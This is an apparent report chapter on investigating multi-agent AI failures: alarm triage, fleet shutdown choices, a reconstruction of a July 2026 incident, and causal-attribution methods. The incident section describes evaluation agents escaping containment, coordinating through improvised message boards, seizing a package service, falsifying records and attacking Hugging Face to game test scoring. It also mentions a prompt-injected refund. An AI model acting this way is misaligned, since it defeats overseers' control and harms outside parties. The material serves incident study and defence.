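The graph can also contain links that had no effect. Paliskara and colleagues tested personal assistants that placed a group order or booking after one user had made a specific request. In 94% to 99% of completed team runs, the assistant placing the order already had the request or another agent had sent it the request. But the request was in that assistant's context at the time of the order in only 47% to 67% of completed team runs. Users got what they asked for in 56% to 68% of cases when the request was in context, and in 19% to 36% when it wasn't.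 A link should therefore show when the text entered an agent's context, not just when another agent sent it.

Even a record that an agent read a page does not establish that the page influenced it. Lütje examined newcomers to the wiki whose first page lacked the other agents' date marker. Of those who later adopted the marker, 40% had already requested pages containing it, compared with 32% of those who did not adopt it. Lütje first took this as evidence that the marker spread through reading, but later withdrew that interpretation, partly because the two groups may have chosen different pages for other reasons.

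Other influences leave no link. Two instances can make the same mistake because they have the same weights, even if they never used the same file. An agent from outside the fleet may not appear as a node, and a person who gives two engineers the same bad advice almost certainly won't.

### Sorting false alarms

Suppose the operator checks 10,000 runs, of which 10 are harmful. The detector catches 95% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On average, it flags 9.5 harmful runs and 99.9 harmless ones, or about 109 in total. The share of alarms that are right is

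$$\frac{0.95 \times 10}{0.95 \times 10 + 0.01 \times 9{,}990} = \frac{9.5}{109.4} \approx 9\%$$

Even if a detector caught all ten harmful runs, only 9% of its alarms would still be correct. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% helps much more, raising that share to 49%. People have to read the alarms, and at 20 minutes each, 109 alarms take about 36 hours. Tired reviewers can overlook the few that are correct. Missed warnings were also part of the July 2026 incident at OpenAI.

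Grouping alarms by a shared cause, such as the same script, file version or instruction, reduces the work. If the 109 alarms have 12 causes, an engineer can read three from each and finish in about 12 hours.

Several flags within a group of related runs can also provide evidence. Suppose 30 runs used the same script and the detector flagged five of them. If false alarms were independent, the expected number of false alarms in the group would be 0.3, and five or more would occur by chance in about one in 87,000 such groups. Even if all 10,000 runs fell into groups of 30, the chance that any group would have five or more false alarms would be about 0.4%.

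But false alarms in a fleet often share causes too. If the detector misreads a harmless comment in the script, it may flag all 30 runs. In the extreme case, where it flags either every run of a script or none, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about three groups of 30 false alarms. A large group would then be no stronger evidence of harm than a single alarm, although grouping would still save the engineer a lot of reading. The operator can check which case is closer to the truth by looking at how often past groups turned out to be harmless.

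Correlation also affects missed detections. If a detector misses 5% of harmful runs and its misses are independent, the chance that it misses all of ten harmful runs is about 1 in 10 trillion. The chance rises to 5% if the runs come from ten copies doing the same harmful thing and the detector treats them all alike.

Grouping can also hide a harmful run among harmless ones. If one run in a group of 20 is harmful, an engineer who reads three at random will miss it 85% of the time. Runs that deleted data or changed permissions should therefore get their own review before the operator groups the rest.

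### How much to stop

At 14:10, the operator can see that forty instances are trying to recreate the billing table but doesn't yet know why it disappeared. They could stop one instance, a batch or the whole fleet.

Stopping one instance interrupts little work, but it only helps if the operator has found the right one and the others aren't doing the same thing. If the operator stops a batch, it should consist of the instances that share the suspected cause, such as the 60 that might have fetched script 0093. Identifying them requires good records, and most of the interrupted tasks will be harmless. Stopping all 200 instances stops any source inside the fleet, even when the operator can't tell the instances apart, but it also halts all the work, including any database operations in progress.

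Suppose stopping an instance costs 1 unit of lost work. The operator thinks there is a 70% chance that instance 41 is the only source of further harm, a 25% chance that the source is somewhere else in the batch of 60, and a 5% chance that it is elsewhere in the fleet. If the harm from leaving the source running is $H$, the expected costs are $1 + 0.3H$ for stopping instance 41, $60 + 0.05H$ for the batch and 200 for the fleet:

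| Harm if the source keeps running | Stop instance 41 | Stop the batch of 60 | Stop all 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | **31** | 65 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 301 | **110** | 200 |
| 10,000 | 3,001 | 560 | **200** |

The probabilities will be rough guesses. But the best choice changes only at harms of about 240 and 2,800 units, so a rough estimate of the harm may be enough.

A broad stop can last much longer than the emergency that prompted it. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after agents took sustained action against real people during a cyber test. It could resume most evaluation activity only around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding real-time monitoring and reassessing how it designs the tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

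*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests rate limits and escalation to human review as milder responses. In the coding fleet, the operator could also remove the permission of `fleet-svc` to create or delete tables. This would prevent another deletion and end the forty competing repairs, while letting all 200 instances continue other work. It would probably be the best first step here because it doesn't require knowing which instance was responsible.

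The operator has to disable script 0093 and any scheduled jobs separately, whichever agents they stop. Suspending instances is better than ending them, since an instance's live context may be the only record of what it had read. Reid and colleagues recommend being able to roll agents back to their last good state, but the operator should copy the current contexts first.

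## Reconstructing the July 2026 incident at OpenAI

OpenAI had already shut the agents down when outside investigators began work on the July 2026 incident, so no live contexts were left to copy. The investigators had to work out which agent did what from old messages and incomplete transcripts. They largely succeeded, but only on their third visit. Some of their earlier conclusions were wrong because they had only part of the records.

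### What happened

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them, each in its own container without direct internet access. But they could all reach Artifactory, a service OpenAI hosted so that agents could install software packages. Agents that got stuck, often because their task was impossible, began leaving messages for one another in the service's storage.

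The roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board sent more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13, according to METR. Most of the agents were trying to find out how OpenAI scored the test. They treated Hugging Face, which hosts datasets and AI models, as a possible source of clues, and about 700 of them joined the attack on its systems. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the scoring check they were trying to get past.

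These are the main events, mostly from OpenAI's technical report:

| Date (2026) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| May 12 | An agent left a note in the package service asking other agents for a missing file |
| late May | An OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A security monitor raised an alert about an ExploitGym run |
| July 4–5 | Agents overloaded the package service, and responders found that agents had taken control of it |
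| July 7 | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed with a rebuilt package service |
| July 8 | Agents started a new message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| July 19 | Another alert led OpenAI to stop the ExploitGym runs |

The start of the July message board is hard to date. OpenAI puts the first message at 16:01 UTC on July 8, while METR puts the first message on the main board at about 23:00. METR reports that the agent that wrote the 23:00 message had discovered seven hours earlier that it could create entries there, and had made several as tests. The 16:01 entry was probably one of those tests. If so, the log correctly recorded that an agent wrote something at 16:01, but only the agent's transcript could show that it wasn't yet trying to reach anyone.

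### Why the warnings did not end it

OpenAI had given its agents a credential for the package service that many workloads shared. In May, agents used it to write and read notes without having to break into anything. As with `fleet-svc`, the credential could not show which agent had written a note.

The first warning came in late May. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reach the internet when they weren't supposed to.

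The second came on June 27, when a security monitor detected a port sweep, in which a program checks many network ports to find services it can connect to. OpenAI's responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run. They also saw that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. Agents broke into Hugging Face exactly two weeks later.

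Late on July 4, the agents' heavy use made the package service unavailable. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Over the next day or so, they blocked the weakness the agents had used, removed the shared credential from new workloads and brought a rebuilt service online. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). Evaluations resumed on July 7, and agents had a new message board the next day.

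The rebuild erased the old message board as a side effect. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July 5 response did not know about the board or the significance of the agents' messages. The people who responded on June 27 had known about the board, but this information apparently did not reach those leaders.

The July repairs also addressed only the fault in the package service. Erasing the board deleted the messages, but the internal model had trained while the earlier board existed. OpenAI later found that training had, in rare cases, reinforced the use of improvised channels. Every copy of the model could share this fault, and no repair to the package service could remove it.

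Removing the shared credential did not give the agents separate identities either. According to OpenAI's timeline, an agent created the new board on July 8 with requests that carried no credential. In May the service could at least have linked a message to the shared account, but with these requests it had no account to record.

Better agent identities would have made the later investigation much easier, but they probably would not have changed the decision on June 27. The responders already knew which evaluation was responsible and could have stopped it without identifying any individual agent.

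OpenAI acknowledges that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. It also says that its current monitor, which reads agents' reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had already studied the incident and used what it learned to improve its monitoring, so the claim is weaker evidence of how the monitor would handle an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour.

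On July 19, an alert about unusual activity by accounts linked to the package service arrived at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their findings the next day.

### Sorting 1.2 million entries

Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between July 29 and August 16.

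The investigators first had to separate the agents' messages from the other data in the storage area. OpenAI's copy of that area contained about 20 million files and directories. The agents had begun their messages with "zz", which narrowed the search to about 1.2 million entries. With help from an OpenAI researcher, METR also checked the other 18.8 million entries, which did not look like deliberate communication.

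Most of the 1.2 million entries were pieces of files. Each entry could hold only a short text, so agents had split files into hundreds or thousands of pieces. METR looked for patterns in the entries' names, put matching pieces in order and tried to decode them. It identified 5,855 files, made up of about 1.05 million entries, and fully decoded 4,489 of them. It also found about 63,000 separate messages. Counting entries would therefore have overstated the number of messages and files by a factor of about 17.

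The entries had times, but the names on them were unreliable because anyone could post under any name. Each transcript belonged to a single agent, but it gave only approximate times for the start and end of the run and none for the actions in between. Matching entries to transcripts was therefore a record linkage problem.

### Estimating missing times

To estimate when an action happened, METR looked for moments when the agent saw the real time, for example because it ran a command that printed the date. It used these as fixed points and assumed that the steps between them were evenly spaced. If an agent saw the time $t_a$ at step $a$ and $t_b$ at step $b$, the estimated time of step $k$ between them is

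$$t_k = t_a + \frac{k-a}{b-a}\,(t_b - t_a)$$

Suppose an agent saw 10:00 at step 200 and 10:20 at step 240. The estimate for step 210 is 10:05. But if the first of those forty steps was a command that took 15 minutes, the true time of step 210 is about 10:16.

In METR's test with hidden times, described earlier, the median error was about 12 seconds. About 90% of the estimates were within a minute and 99.8% within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. METR also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. The ten that METR had used as fixed points were right to within a few seconds, and its estimates for the other ten to within a few minutes. This was a fairer test because OpenAI could supply times missing from the transcripts, but ten estimates are too few to tell how common large errors are.

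An error of a few minutes can matter when determining which agent had an idea first, though not when determining which day an agent joined the attack. On July 10, for instance, an agent created a personal mailbox on the board, and another agent copied the idea about seven minutes later. The order is clear in that case because the second agent's transcript shows the agent inspecting the first mailbox before creating its own.

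### What 285 transcripts missed

METR began with about 80 transcripts and had about 285 by its second visit. OpenAI had chosen these by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's infrastructure. To find out how much was missing, METR took 100 random messages from the board and looked for their authors in the transcripts. It judged that 15 of the messages concerned the attack, but found the authors of only three of those. OpenAI later searched the same transcripts more thoroughly and found the authors of six.

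METR's first search had therefore missed at least half of the authors it could have found. An investigator can't assume that an unmatched message came from an agent outside the records, because the search may have failed.

Fifteen messages are also too few for a precise estimate. The 95% interval is about 7% to 45% for three out of 15, and 20% to 64% for six out of 15. OpenAI then repeated the test with 2,000 random messages. It picked out about 300 that were clearly about attacking Hugging Face and traced 25% of them. The sampling error on that figure is about five percentage points either way. OpenAI estimated the true share at roughly 30%, because its search had also missed some authors.

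So transcripts that OpenAI had selected for signs of the attack contained less than a third of the agents' messages about it. From these transcripts, METR could not tell how sophisticated the agents' coordination was, or whether each handle belonged to one consistent agent. While working with them, it also mistook part of two agents' handles for a stage of a joint project.

For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler search, collecting every ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to July 13 that mentioned both the board's storage area and the "zz" marker. This produced 1,196 transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. The new search was better because it was based on use of the shared channel rather than on anyone's idea of what an attack looks like.

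The operator who lost the billing table could make the same mistake by searching the fleet's transcripts only for `DROP TABLE`. That search would probably find instance 112, which wrote the script. It would miss instance 17, which only wrote a note, and perhaps instance 41, whose transcript might record only that it ran the pending scripts. The operator would find all three by collecting the transcripts of every instance that used the notes file or fetched script 0093.

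### Tracing messages in the full set

With about 1,300 transcripts, METR took a new random sample of 100 messages and instructed an AI agent to search for the exact action that wrote each one. If the agent failed at first, it had to try again by other means. METR reports these results:

| Result of the search | Messages |
| --- | --- |
| Found the agent and the exact action | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but its transcript ended before the message | 3 |
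| Found the agent, but a reset had erased that part of its transcript | 2 |
| Found the likely agent, but not the action, for unknown reasons | 1 |
| Found the agent that probably wrote a script that posted the message | 1 |
| Found no agent | 1 |

The rows add up to 101, but METR's summary lists 100 messages: 93 exact matches, six matches to an agent only and one failure. METR may have counted one message twice. One of the three messages in the second row came from a background script, so it would also fit in the fifth row.

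With a sample of 100, the share of all messages that METR could trace to an exact action might be somewhat higher or lower than 93%. A standard formula for the 95% interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat p = 0.93$, $n = 100$ and $z = 1.96$. The result is about 86% to 97%. For the 99 messages that METR traced at least to an agent, the interval is about 95% to 99.8%. METR concludes that the agents in its transcripts wrote "well over 95%" of the relevant messages, which is plausible but slightly stronger than the sample alone supports.

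These intervals account for sampling error but not for wrong matches. METR published no separate estimate of how often a match was wrong. But errors among the 93 are probably rare, because finding the action that posted a message in a transcript is much stronger evidence than a similarity in style or timing.

The sample covered only the main message board and left out files. OpenAI estimates that this board held at least 95% of the agents' unauthorised communication through the package service. If 93% of the board's communication is traceable, METR could trace about 88% of all unauthorised communication through the service to an exact action. Agents also exchanged some information through outside services, which would lower the figure a little further.

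Most of the failures had ordinary causes. METR separately estimates that resets erased 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the board. Some transcripts also stopped early. The background script posted its message about three and a half hours after the last recorded activity of the agent that started it, and METR could not tell whether that agent was still running then.

Once METR had matched most of the messages to the agents that wrote them, it could trace how agents assigned work to one another. While it was active, the second PHASEONE agent sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work from it, directly or through other agents. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from 17% to 48%.

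If the package service had required a separate credential for each agent, its log could have immediately identified the sender of nearly every message. Recovering most of that information instead took three visits and the transcripts of more than a thousand agents.

### Handles and lost memories

Agents chose their own handles on the board, often from the name or number of their task. Several agents could have the same task, so some handles were nearly identical. For example, 23619B, 23619E and 23619F apparently belonged to three agents working on the same task. Some agents' handles also varied. For example, METR calls one agent CDA23 in its text and CDA in a table.

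On its third visit, METR could trace almost any message to its author and found that a handle usually did belong to one agent, so it uses the handles as names in its report. This was reasonable only because METR had checked the handles against the transcripts. An investigator who had only the board would not have known how far to trust the handles.

The agents had the same problem. At about 07:00 UTC on July 13, one agent admitted on the board that it had accidentally impersonated another because it had mixed up their handles. Its message had also set off an action it had not intended. Another agent reasoned that anyone could post under any name, so a message might come from an impostor.

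In another case, an agent could not recognise its own messages. METR linked two of the sampled messages to a period erased by a reset, and both came from this agent. The reset had also restored the agent's memory to an earlier state, and in its later reasoning the agent mentioned seeing messages that it did not remember sending. If an investigator had asked whether it wrote them, the agent might have said no without intending to deceive.

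### Signatures without a root of trust

Shortly after the accidental impersonation, an agent called CDA23 introduced signed messages. It posted a public key under its handle so that other agents could check its signatures. Nineteen agents posted keys between 07:33 and 09:51 UTC that morning, and by the end of the day they had signed 429 messages, less than 1% of the week's messages. CDA23 signed 90 of these, and three agents signed one each.

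A valid signature showed which key had signed a message, but not who held the key. The agents' scheme had no *root of trust*, a starting point that everyone already has reason to rely on, such as an identity service that checks a new process before issuing its certificate. If an impostor had posted a key under the name APR05 before the real APR05 did, every message signed with that key would have passed the check, and the real APR05 would have looked like the impostor.

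Similar handles made this sort of confusion more likely. Two of the 19 agents were called APR05 and APR25, and they posted their keys about six minutes apart. METR also found an agent that apparently acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

Still, if 90 messages carry valid signatures from one key, they probably have the same author, even if the handle varies. An investigator who matched any one of them to a transcript could then identify the author of all 90, unless agents had shared the key. METR never made that match for CDA23, because the agent was missing from the first set of transcripts and METR had no time to look for it in the full set.

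### Evidence from OpenAI, analysis by a model

METR depended on OpenAI for nearly all of its evidence. It could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems itself. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered and had the right to remove non-public information from the report, though METR says it noted any important removals. In return, OpenAI provided unusually good access, including to the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI stated that it had not redacted the transcripts, and METR noticed no evidence that it had. However, agents had falsified parts of some records.

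The larger difficulty was the amount of text. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. If the average was three million, the 1,300 transcripts contained about 3.9 billion tokens, or nearly three billion words, which would take one person reading 250 words a minute about a century of full-time work. METR therefore delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI.

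GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR did not catch any of its analysis agents lying, but it is not confident that it would have noticed. The agents made ordinary errors fairly often. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One described an attempt to submit harmful code to Hugging Face without making clear that the attempt was malicious and deceptive. METR had a second analysis agent review the case, and it suggested that the first might have made the attempt sound too concerning, partly because other agents on the board had approved it. A second copy's review is a weak check if both copies make the same mistakes.

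This affects some of METR's findings more than others. The figure of 93 traced messages is relatively reliable, because a person can compare each message with the action in the transcript. The figure of about 700 attackers depends on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgement of what counted as taking part. The agents' motives are the least certain. An analysis agent examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and classified 97 as seeking information about the scoring system or access to it. METR had no time to check those classifications in detail.

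## Finding which agent caused an outcome

Even a perfect log of who did what is not enough to determine whose action mattered, because it records only what happened, not what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Suppose the operator of the coding fleet has traced every event to an instance. Instance 17 wrote the false note, instance 112 read it and wrote script 0093, and instance 41 ran the script, which deleted the billing table.

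The usual test of a cause is whether the outcome would have happened *but for* the action. Without the note, instance 112 would probably not have written the script, and without the script, the table would still be there. Instance 41 sent the command, but its action may have mattered least. Every instance runs the pending scripts before it tests its code, so if instance 41 had stopped at 14:06, another instance would probably have deleted the table within minutes.

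### Reading the log backwards

The oldest method is to start at the harm and keep asking where the information behind each action came from. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, use a language model to do this:

1. Find the step at which the failure becomes visible.
2. Trace the information used in that step back to the steps that produced it, and repeat.
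3. Read the resulting chain forwards, marking where an error enters, where an agent passes it on and where an agent corrects it.
4. Shortlist up to four steps, including any that started a loop in which agents repeat themselves without progress.
5. Choose the step whose correction would most plausibly have prevented the failure.

For the deleted table, the chain leads back to the note. Whether instance 112 only passed on the error is a matter of judgement. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) uses a model to label how each agent used the information it received. Passing on an existing error gets one label, while adopting information without verifying it counts as a new error. Both labels fit instance 112, which repeated instance 17's mistake and also wrote a script to delete a table without checking whether anything used it. In tests on four sets of failed runs, using only the dependencies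 between steps gave mixed results. Adding the labels raised accuracy in finding the decisive step by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points.

Automated tracing can be very cheap. Guo and colleagues estimate that tracing all 1,228 of their test runs cost about $1.90. People are much slower. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), experts needed about 31 minutes each to mark the faulty steps in a run, and the runs averaged 33 steps.

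The usual mistake in reading the log backward from the outcome is to treat a connection as a cause. This method also misses whatever the log leaves out, such as an unrecorded read of the notes file or a check that nobody made. And it has no natural stopping point, since instance 17 may have written the note because of an ambiguous instruction, and someone had a reason for writing that instruction.

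### Asking a model to judge the log

An operator can also give a model the task and the whole log, then ask which agent and which step caused the failure. Other versions show the model one step at a time, or repeatedly ask which half of the remaining log contains the error.

Researchers usually test such judges on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of agents on general assistant tasks. Automatically generated teams produced 126 of the runs, with an average length of 8.7 steps. A hand-built team called Magentic-One produced the other 58, with an average length of 51.6 steps. For each run, experts agreed on the *decisive error*, the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

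Early results were poor. In the comparison by Liao and colleagues, a model that read the whole log at once named the right agent in 60% of the generated runs and 48% of the hand-built ones. It named the right step in only 16% and 5%, compared with 19% and 4% for random guessing.

The best judges in late 2026 are much better, mainly because they combine a model's judgement with backward tracing. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, first map which steps used which information and then trace how suspected errors spread. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, select the steps that handoffs and repeated content link to the final result, and give the model full details of only those. The table shows their best results for naming the step, with the simple whole-log question for comparison:

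| Method | Model | Test runs | Right agent | Right step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole log at once | GLM-5.2 | Who&When | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| Deng and colleagues | GLM-5.2 | Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Luo and colleagues | GLM-5.3-Flash | Who&When | 66.3% | 46.7% |
| Deng and colleagues | GLM-5.2 | Who&When Pro (300 text runs) | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| Luo and colleagues | GLM-5.3-Flash | LongRCA (1,140 runs) | 52.3% | 23.6% |

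The LongRCA runs average 156 steps, still far fewer than 200 agents would take in an afternoon. An operator should therefore expect a judge that reads the whole fleet's log to miss the exact step most of the time. Length may not explain the whole drop in accuracy, though, because Luo and colleagues gave the judge the correct answer to each task on Who&When but not on LongRCA.

The 80% figure comes from artificial failures. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, which its designers made by replaying a successful run exactly up to some point and then inserting an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the designers kept only the runs in which the inserted error turned success into failure. This makes the labels unusually trustworthy, but an inserted error may be easier to spot than a natural one. Guo and colleagues found that the orchestrator's records revealed the inserted step in 636 of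 811 Magentic-One runs. They removed those records before testing.

Scores on natural failures are low partly because the benchmark accepts only one answer, so it counts some defensible answers as wrong. In a study by In and colleagues, three experts independently marked faulty steps in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16% were marked by all three, and 56% were marked by just one. For example, one expert may think the agents should have searched the web first, while another finds it reasonable to start by writing code.

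High scores can also be misleading. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied simulated customer service agents, which mostly failed by giving up. Always choosing the last step, without reading anything, gave the right answer 67% to 96% of the time. Some published judges clearly beat simple rules like this on other data, but anyone choosing a judge should ask how it compares with them.

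Token use varies a lot between versions. On LongRCA with the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, reading the whole log took about 53,000 tokens per run and found the right step 1% of the time. Going step by step took 950,000 tokens and found it 8% of the time. Luo and colleagues' selective method took 22,000 tokens and found it 22% of the time.

*Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that judges often confuse symptoms with causes. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) gives the example of a support agent that reads a customer message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund, decides to obey, and calls the refund tool. A judge might blame the tool call, although it only carried out the decision to obey. In the coding fleet, the equivalent mistake would be to blame instance 41.

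### Replaying the run with one action changed

A replay tests a causal claim by experiment. Liao and colleagues' last step only asks a model to imagine the corrected run, whereas *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues for actually running it. Shah's procedure is:

1. Restore exactly what the agent had before step $k$, including its instructions, tools and messages.
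2. Change the step, for example by drawing a new action from the same model, forcing a particular action or altering a tool's result.
3. Let the run continue from there and record whether the harm occurs.
4. Repeat this many times and compare the results with the original run.

If the original run ended in harm, the estimated effect of the step is

$$\Delta_k = 1 - P(\text{harm} \mid \text{step } k \text{ changed})$$

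*CausalFlow* (2026) uses replays to look for the smallest change that turns failure into success, which gives the operator a possible fix as well as a cause. The operator of the coding fleet could replay the afternoon with a correct note, with a harmless script 0093, and without instance 41's command. They would need a copy of the repository and the database, because Shah's method does not cover tools with real side effects.

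Replays take a lot of computation because each comparison needs many runs. Suppose a change lowers the chance of harm from 90% to 80%. The operator needs about 200 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. If every run involves 200 agents working for half an hour, that is 20,000 agent-hours per version. It makes sense to first use backward tracing or a judge to shortlist the agents that could plausibly matter, and then replay only those.

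Many failures have no decisive step to find by replay. Naagarajan and Streif looked for the earliest change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer complete the task. Only 66 of 596 failures (11%) contained such a change. In most of the others, the agent could still have succeeded when it stopped.

### Why replays of a fleet can mislead

Replaying a run unchanged may give a different result. Shah notes that the output of hosted models can vary even with their randomness setting at zero, partly because the exact arithmetic depends on how many requests the server processes together. Running a model on the operator's own machine can avoid this. Shah got exact replays from such a model with a fixed random seed and no other requests running.

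Randomness can also make an irrelevant step look important. Suppose step 1 has no influence on the outcome, and step 2 goes wrong 30% of the time, including in the recorded run. Replaying from step 1 also redraws step 2, so harm occurs in only 30% of replays, and step 1 seems to have an effect of 70 percentage points. Harm also occurs in 30% of replays from step 2, but in 100% of replays from step 3, because the mistake has already happened. Shah solves this by choosing the latest step at which a new draw still makes a clear difference, which here is step 2.

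Finding the cause is harder in a fleet because the other agents may react to a change in one of them. The operator can keep the other agents' actions as recorded, as *AUDITA* (2026) does when it tests one of two planning agents. The operator can also let them respond, as *HANSARD* (2026) does, even if they then make up for the missing agent.

The choice changes the answer for instance 41. If the other 199 instances repeat exactly what they did, no other instance runs script 0093 and the table remains intact, so instance 41's command was necessary. If they can respond, one of them runs the script a little later, so instance 41's command made almost no difference. Both results are correct answers to different questions, so an incident report should state which rule the replay used.

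Neither rule is fully realistic. If the instances repeat their recorded actions, forty of them would try to recreate a table that still exists. If they respond freely, small timing differences can change which instance reads a file first and therefore what everyone does next. The more agents there are, the more replays the operator needs to separate the effect of the change from this noise. *HANSARD* sensibly treats a negative result as "no cause found" among the groups of agents it tested, never as proof that an agent played no part.

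### Sharing responsibility by average contribution

The *Shapley value*, from game theory, divides an outcome among several agents. Imagine adding the agents to an empty system one at a time, in every possible order. Each agent's share is the average change in the outcome when it joins:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

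$N$ is the set of all $n$ agents, $S$ is a group that does not include agent $i$, and $v(S)$ is the probability of harm when only the agents in $S$ act as they did. The shares add up to the harm the agents caused together.

If everyone outside the three instances acts as recorded, deleting the table requires all three, so each gets a share of 1/3. If other instances would have run the script anyway, the deletion requires only the note and the script, so instances 17 and 112 get 1/2 each and instance 41 gets zero.

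With three agents there are only 8 groups to test, but 20 agents form about a million groups and 200 form about $10^{60}$. Evaluators therefore usually sample random orders of the agents. Shah tested this method on an artificial run in which two steps caused harm only together. Those steps received scores of 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant step received about zero. The scores summed to 0.909, close to the true total of 0.91, but the test had only three steps and a known answer.

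Shapley values are easy to over-interpret. They depend on which agents the operator includes and on how the operator defines an agent's absence. Replacing an agent with one that does nothing can give a different result from replacing it with one that does the job properly. A share of 1/3 can also look like a finding of fault, although the calculation ignores what the agent knew.

### Three copies of one mistake

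Copies of a model often make the same mistake at the same time, which makes causal tests difficult to apply. Suppose three copies each start the same heavy query on a database that can handle one such query but crashes if any two run at once.

If three copies of an agent crash a database and any two would have been enough, removing any one copy would not have prevented the crash. Under the "but for" test, none of them caused it, although it would not have happened if all three had been absent. The Shapley value avoids this by averaging each copy's contribution over every order in which the copies could join. The second copy to join always causes the crash, and each copy is second in two of the six possible orders, so each gets 1/3.

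Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer another measure, the *degree of responsibility*. If $k$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before an agent's action becomes decisive, its degree of responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

In an 11–0 vote, five others would have to switch sides before one voter's choice decided the result, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each voter on the winning side has a degree of 1. For the three queries, removing one copy makes each of the others decisive, so every copy has a degree of 1/2.

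The zero is useful for repair because it correctly indicates that fixing or suspending one copy would not have prevented the crash, so the operator has to stop at least two. To find such combinations, the operator must test groups as well as single agents. *HANSARD* compares the harm prevented by stopping all the agents with the harm accounted for by removing them one at a time. A large gap is a sign that several agents may be duplicating a harmful act, whether by accident or to hide who is responsible.

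The Shapley value is more suitable for dividing blame. If three teams own the copies and must split the cost of the outage, 1/3 each is a natural starting point. Degrees of responsibility wouldn't work because they add up to 3/2. Some estimates of the Shapley value that take less computation wouldn't work either. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) approximates each agent's value by removing only that agent, which would again give each copy zero.

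Blame should also depend on what each copy could have known. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) describes ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet, and none of them knows who. The marksman who fires the fatal shot has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a *degree of blame* of 1/10. The degree of blame is the responsibility an agent should expect to have, given what it knows. A copy that was certain no other copy was running the query would have a degree of blame of 0, since one query is harmless. This does not settle whether the copy's owner is legally liable.

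To prevent a recurrence, the operator needs to know why all three copies started the query. None of these numbers is enough for that, because the same three copies may never run together again.

### When no single agent is at fault

Many failures have several plausible causes, In and colleagues argue, and some outcomes seem to have no faulty agent. This can happen when every agent in a team leaves a check to the others, or through the gradual drift that Reid and colleagues describe.

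One reply is that the operator should then name a cause the agents share, such as a prompt, a model or the design of the system. The three queries show why this is often right. Suppose the copies' common instructions told them to refresh the database's statistics at noon. Without that instruction there is no crash, so it passes the "but for" test that every copy failed. The instruction also gets the largest Shapley value if the operator treats it as a fourth participant. The crash now needs the instruction and any two copies, so the instruction completes the set whenever it comes third or fourth in the order. That happens half the time, so its share is 1/2 and each copy's falls to 1/6.

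Evidence from real failures also supports looking beyond individual agents for the cause. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes a study of more than 1,600 runs, which found that poor coordination and flaws in system design were as harmful as individual models' errors.

Saying that the agents' shared model caused an outcome can be true but useless, because the model is a cause of almost everything the fleet does, including its successes. Naming the model is useful only if a realistic alternative would have made the harm less likely. The operator can test this by replaying the run with a different model or prompt. This explanation also fails when agents from different companies, with different models and instructions, cause harm together. The operator may then be able to name only the group and the rules under which its members interacted.

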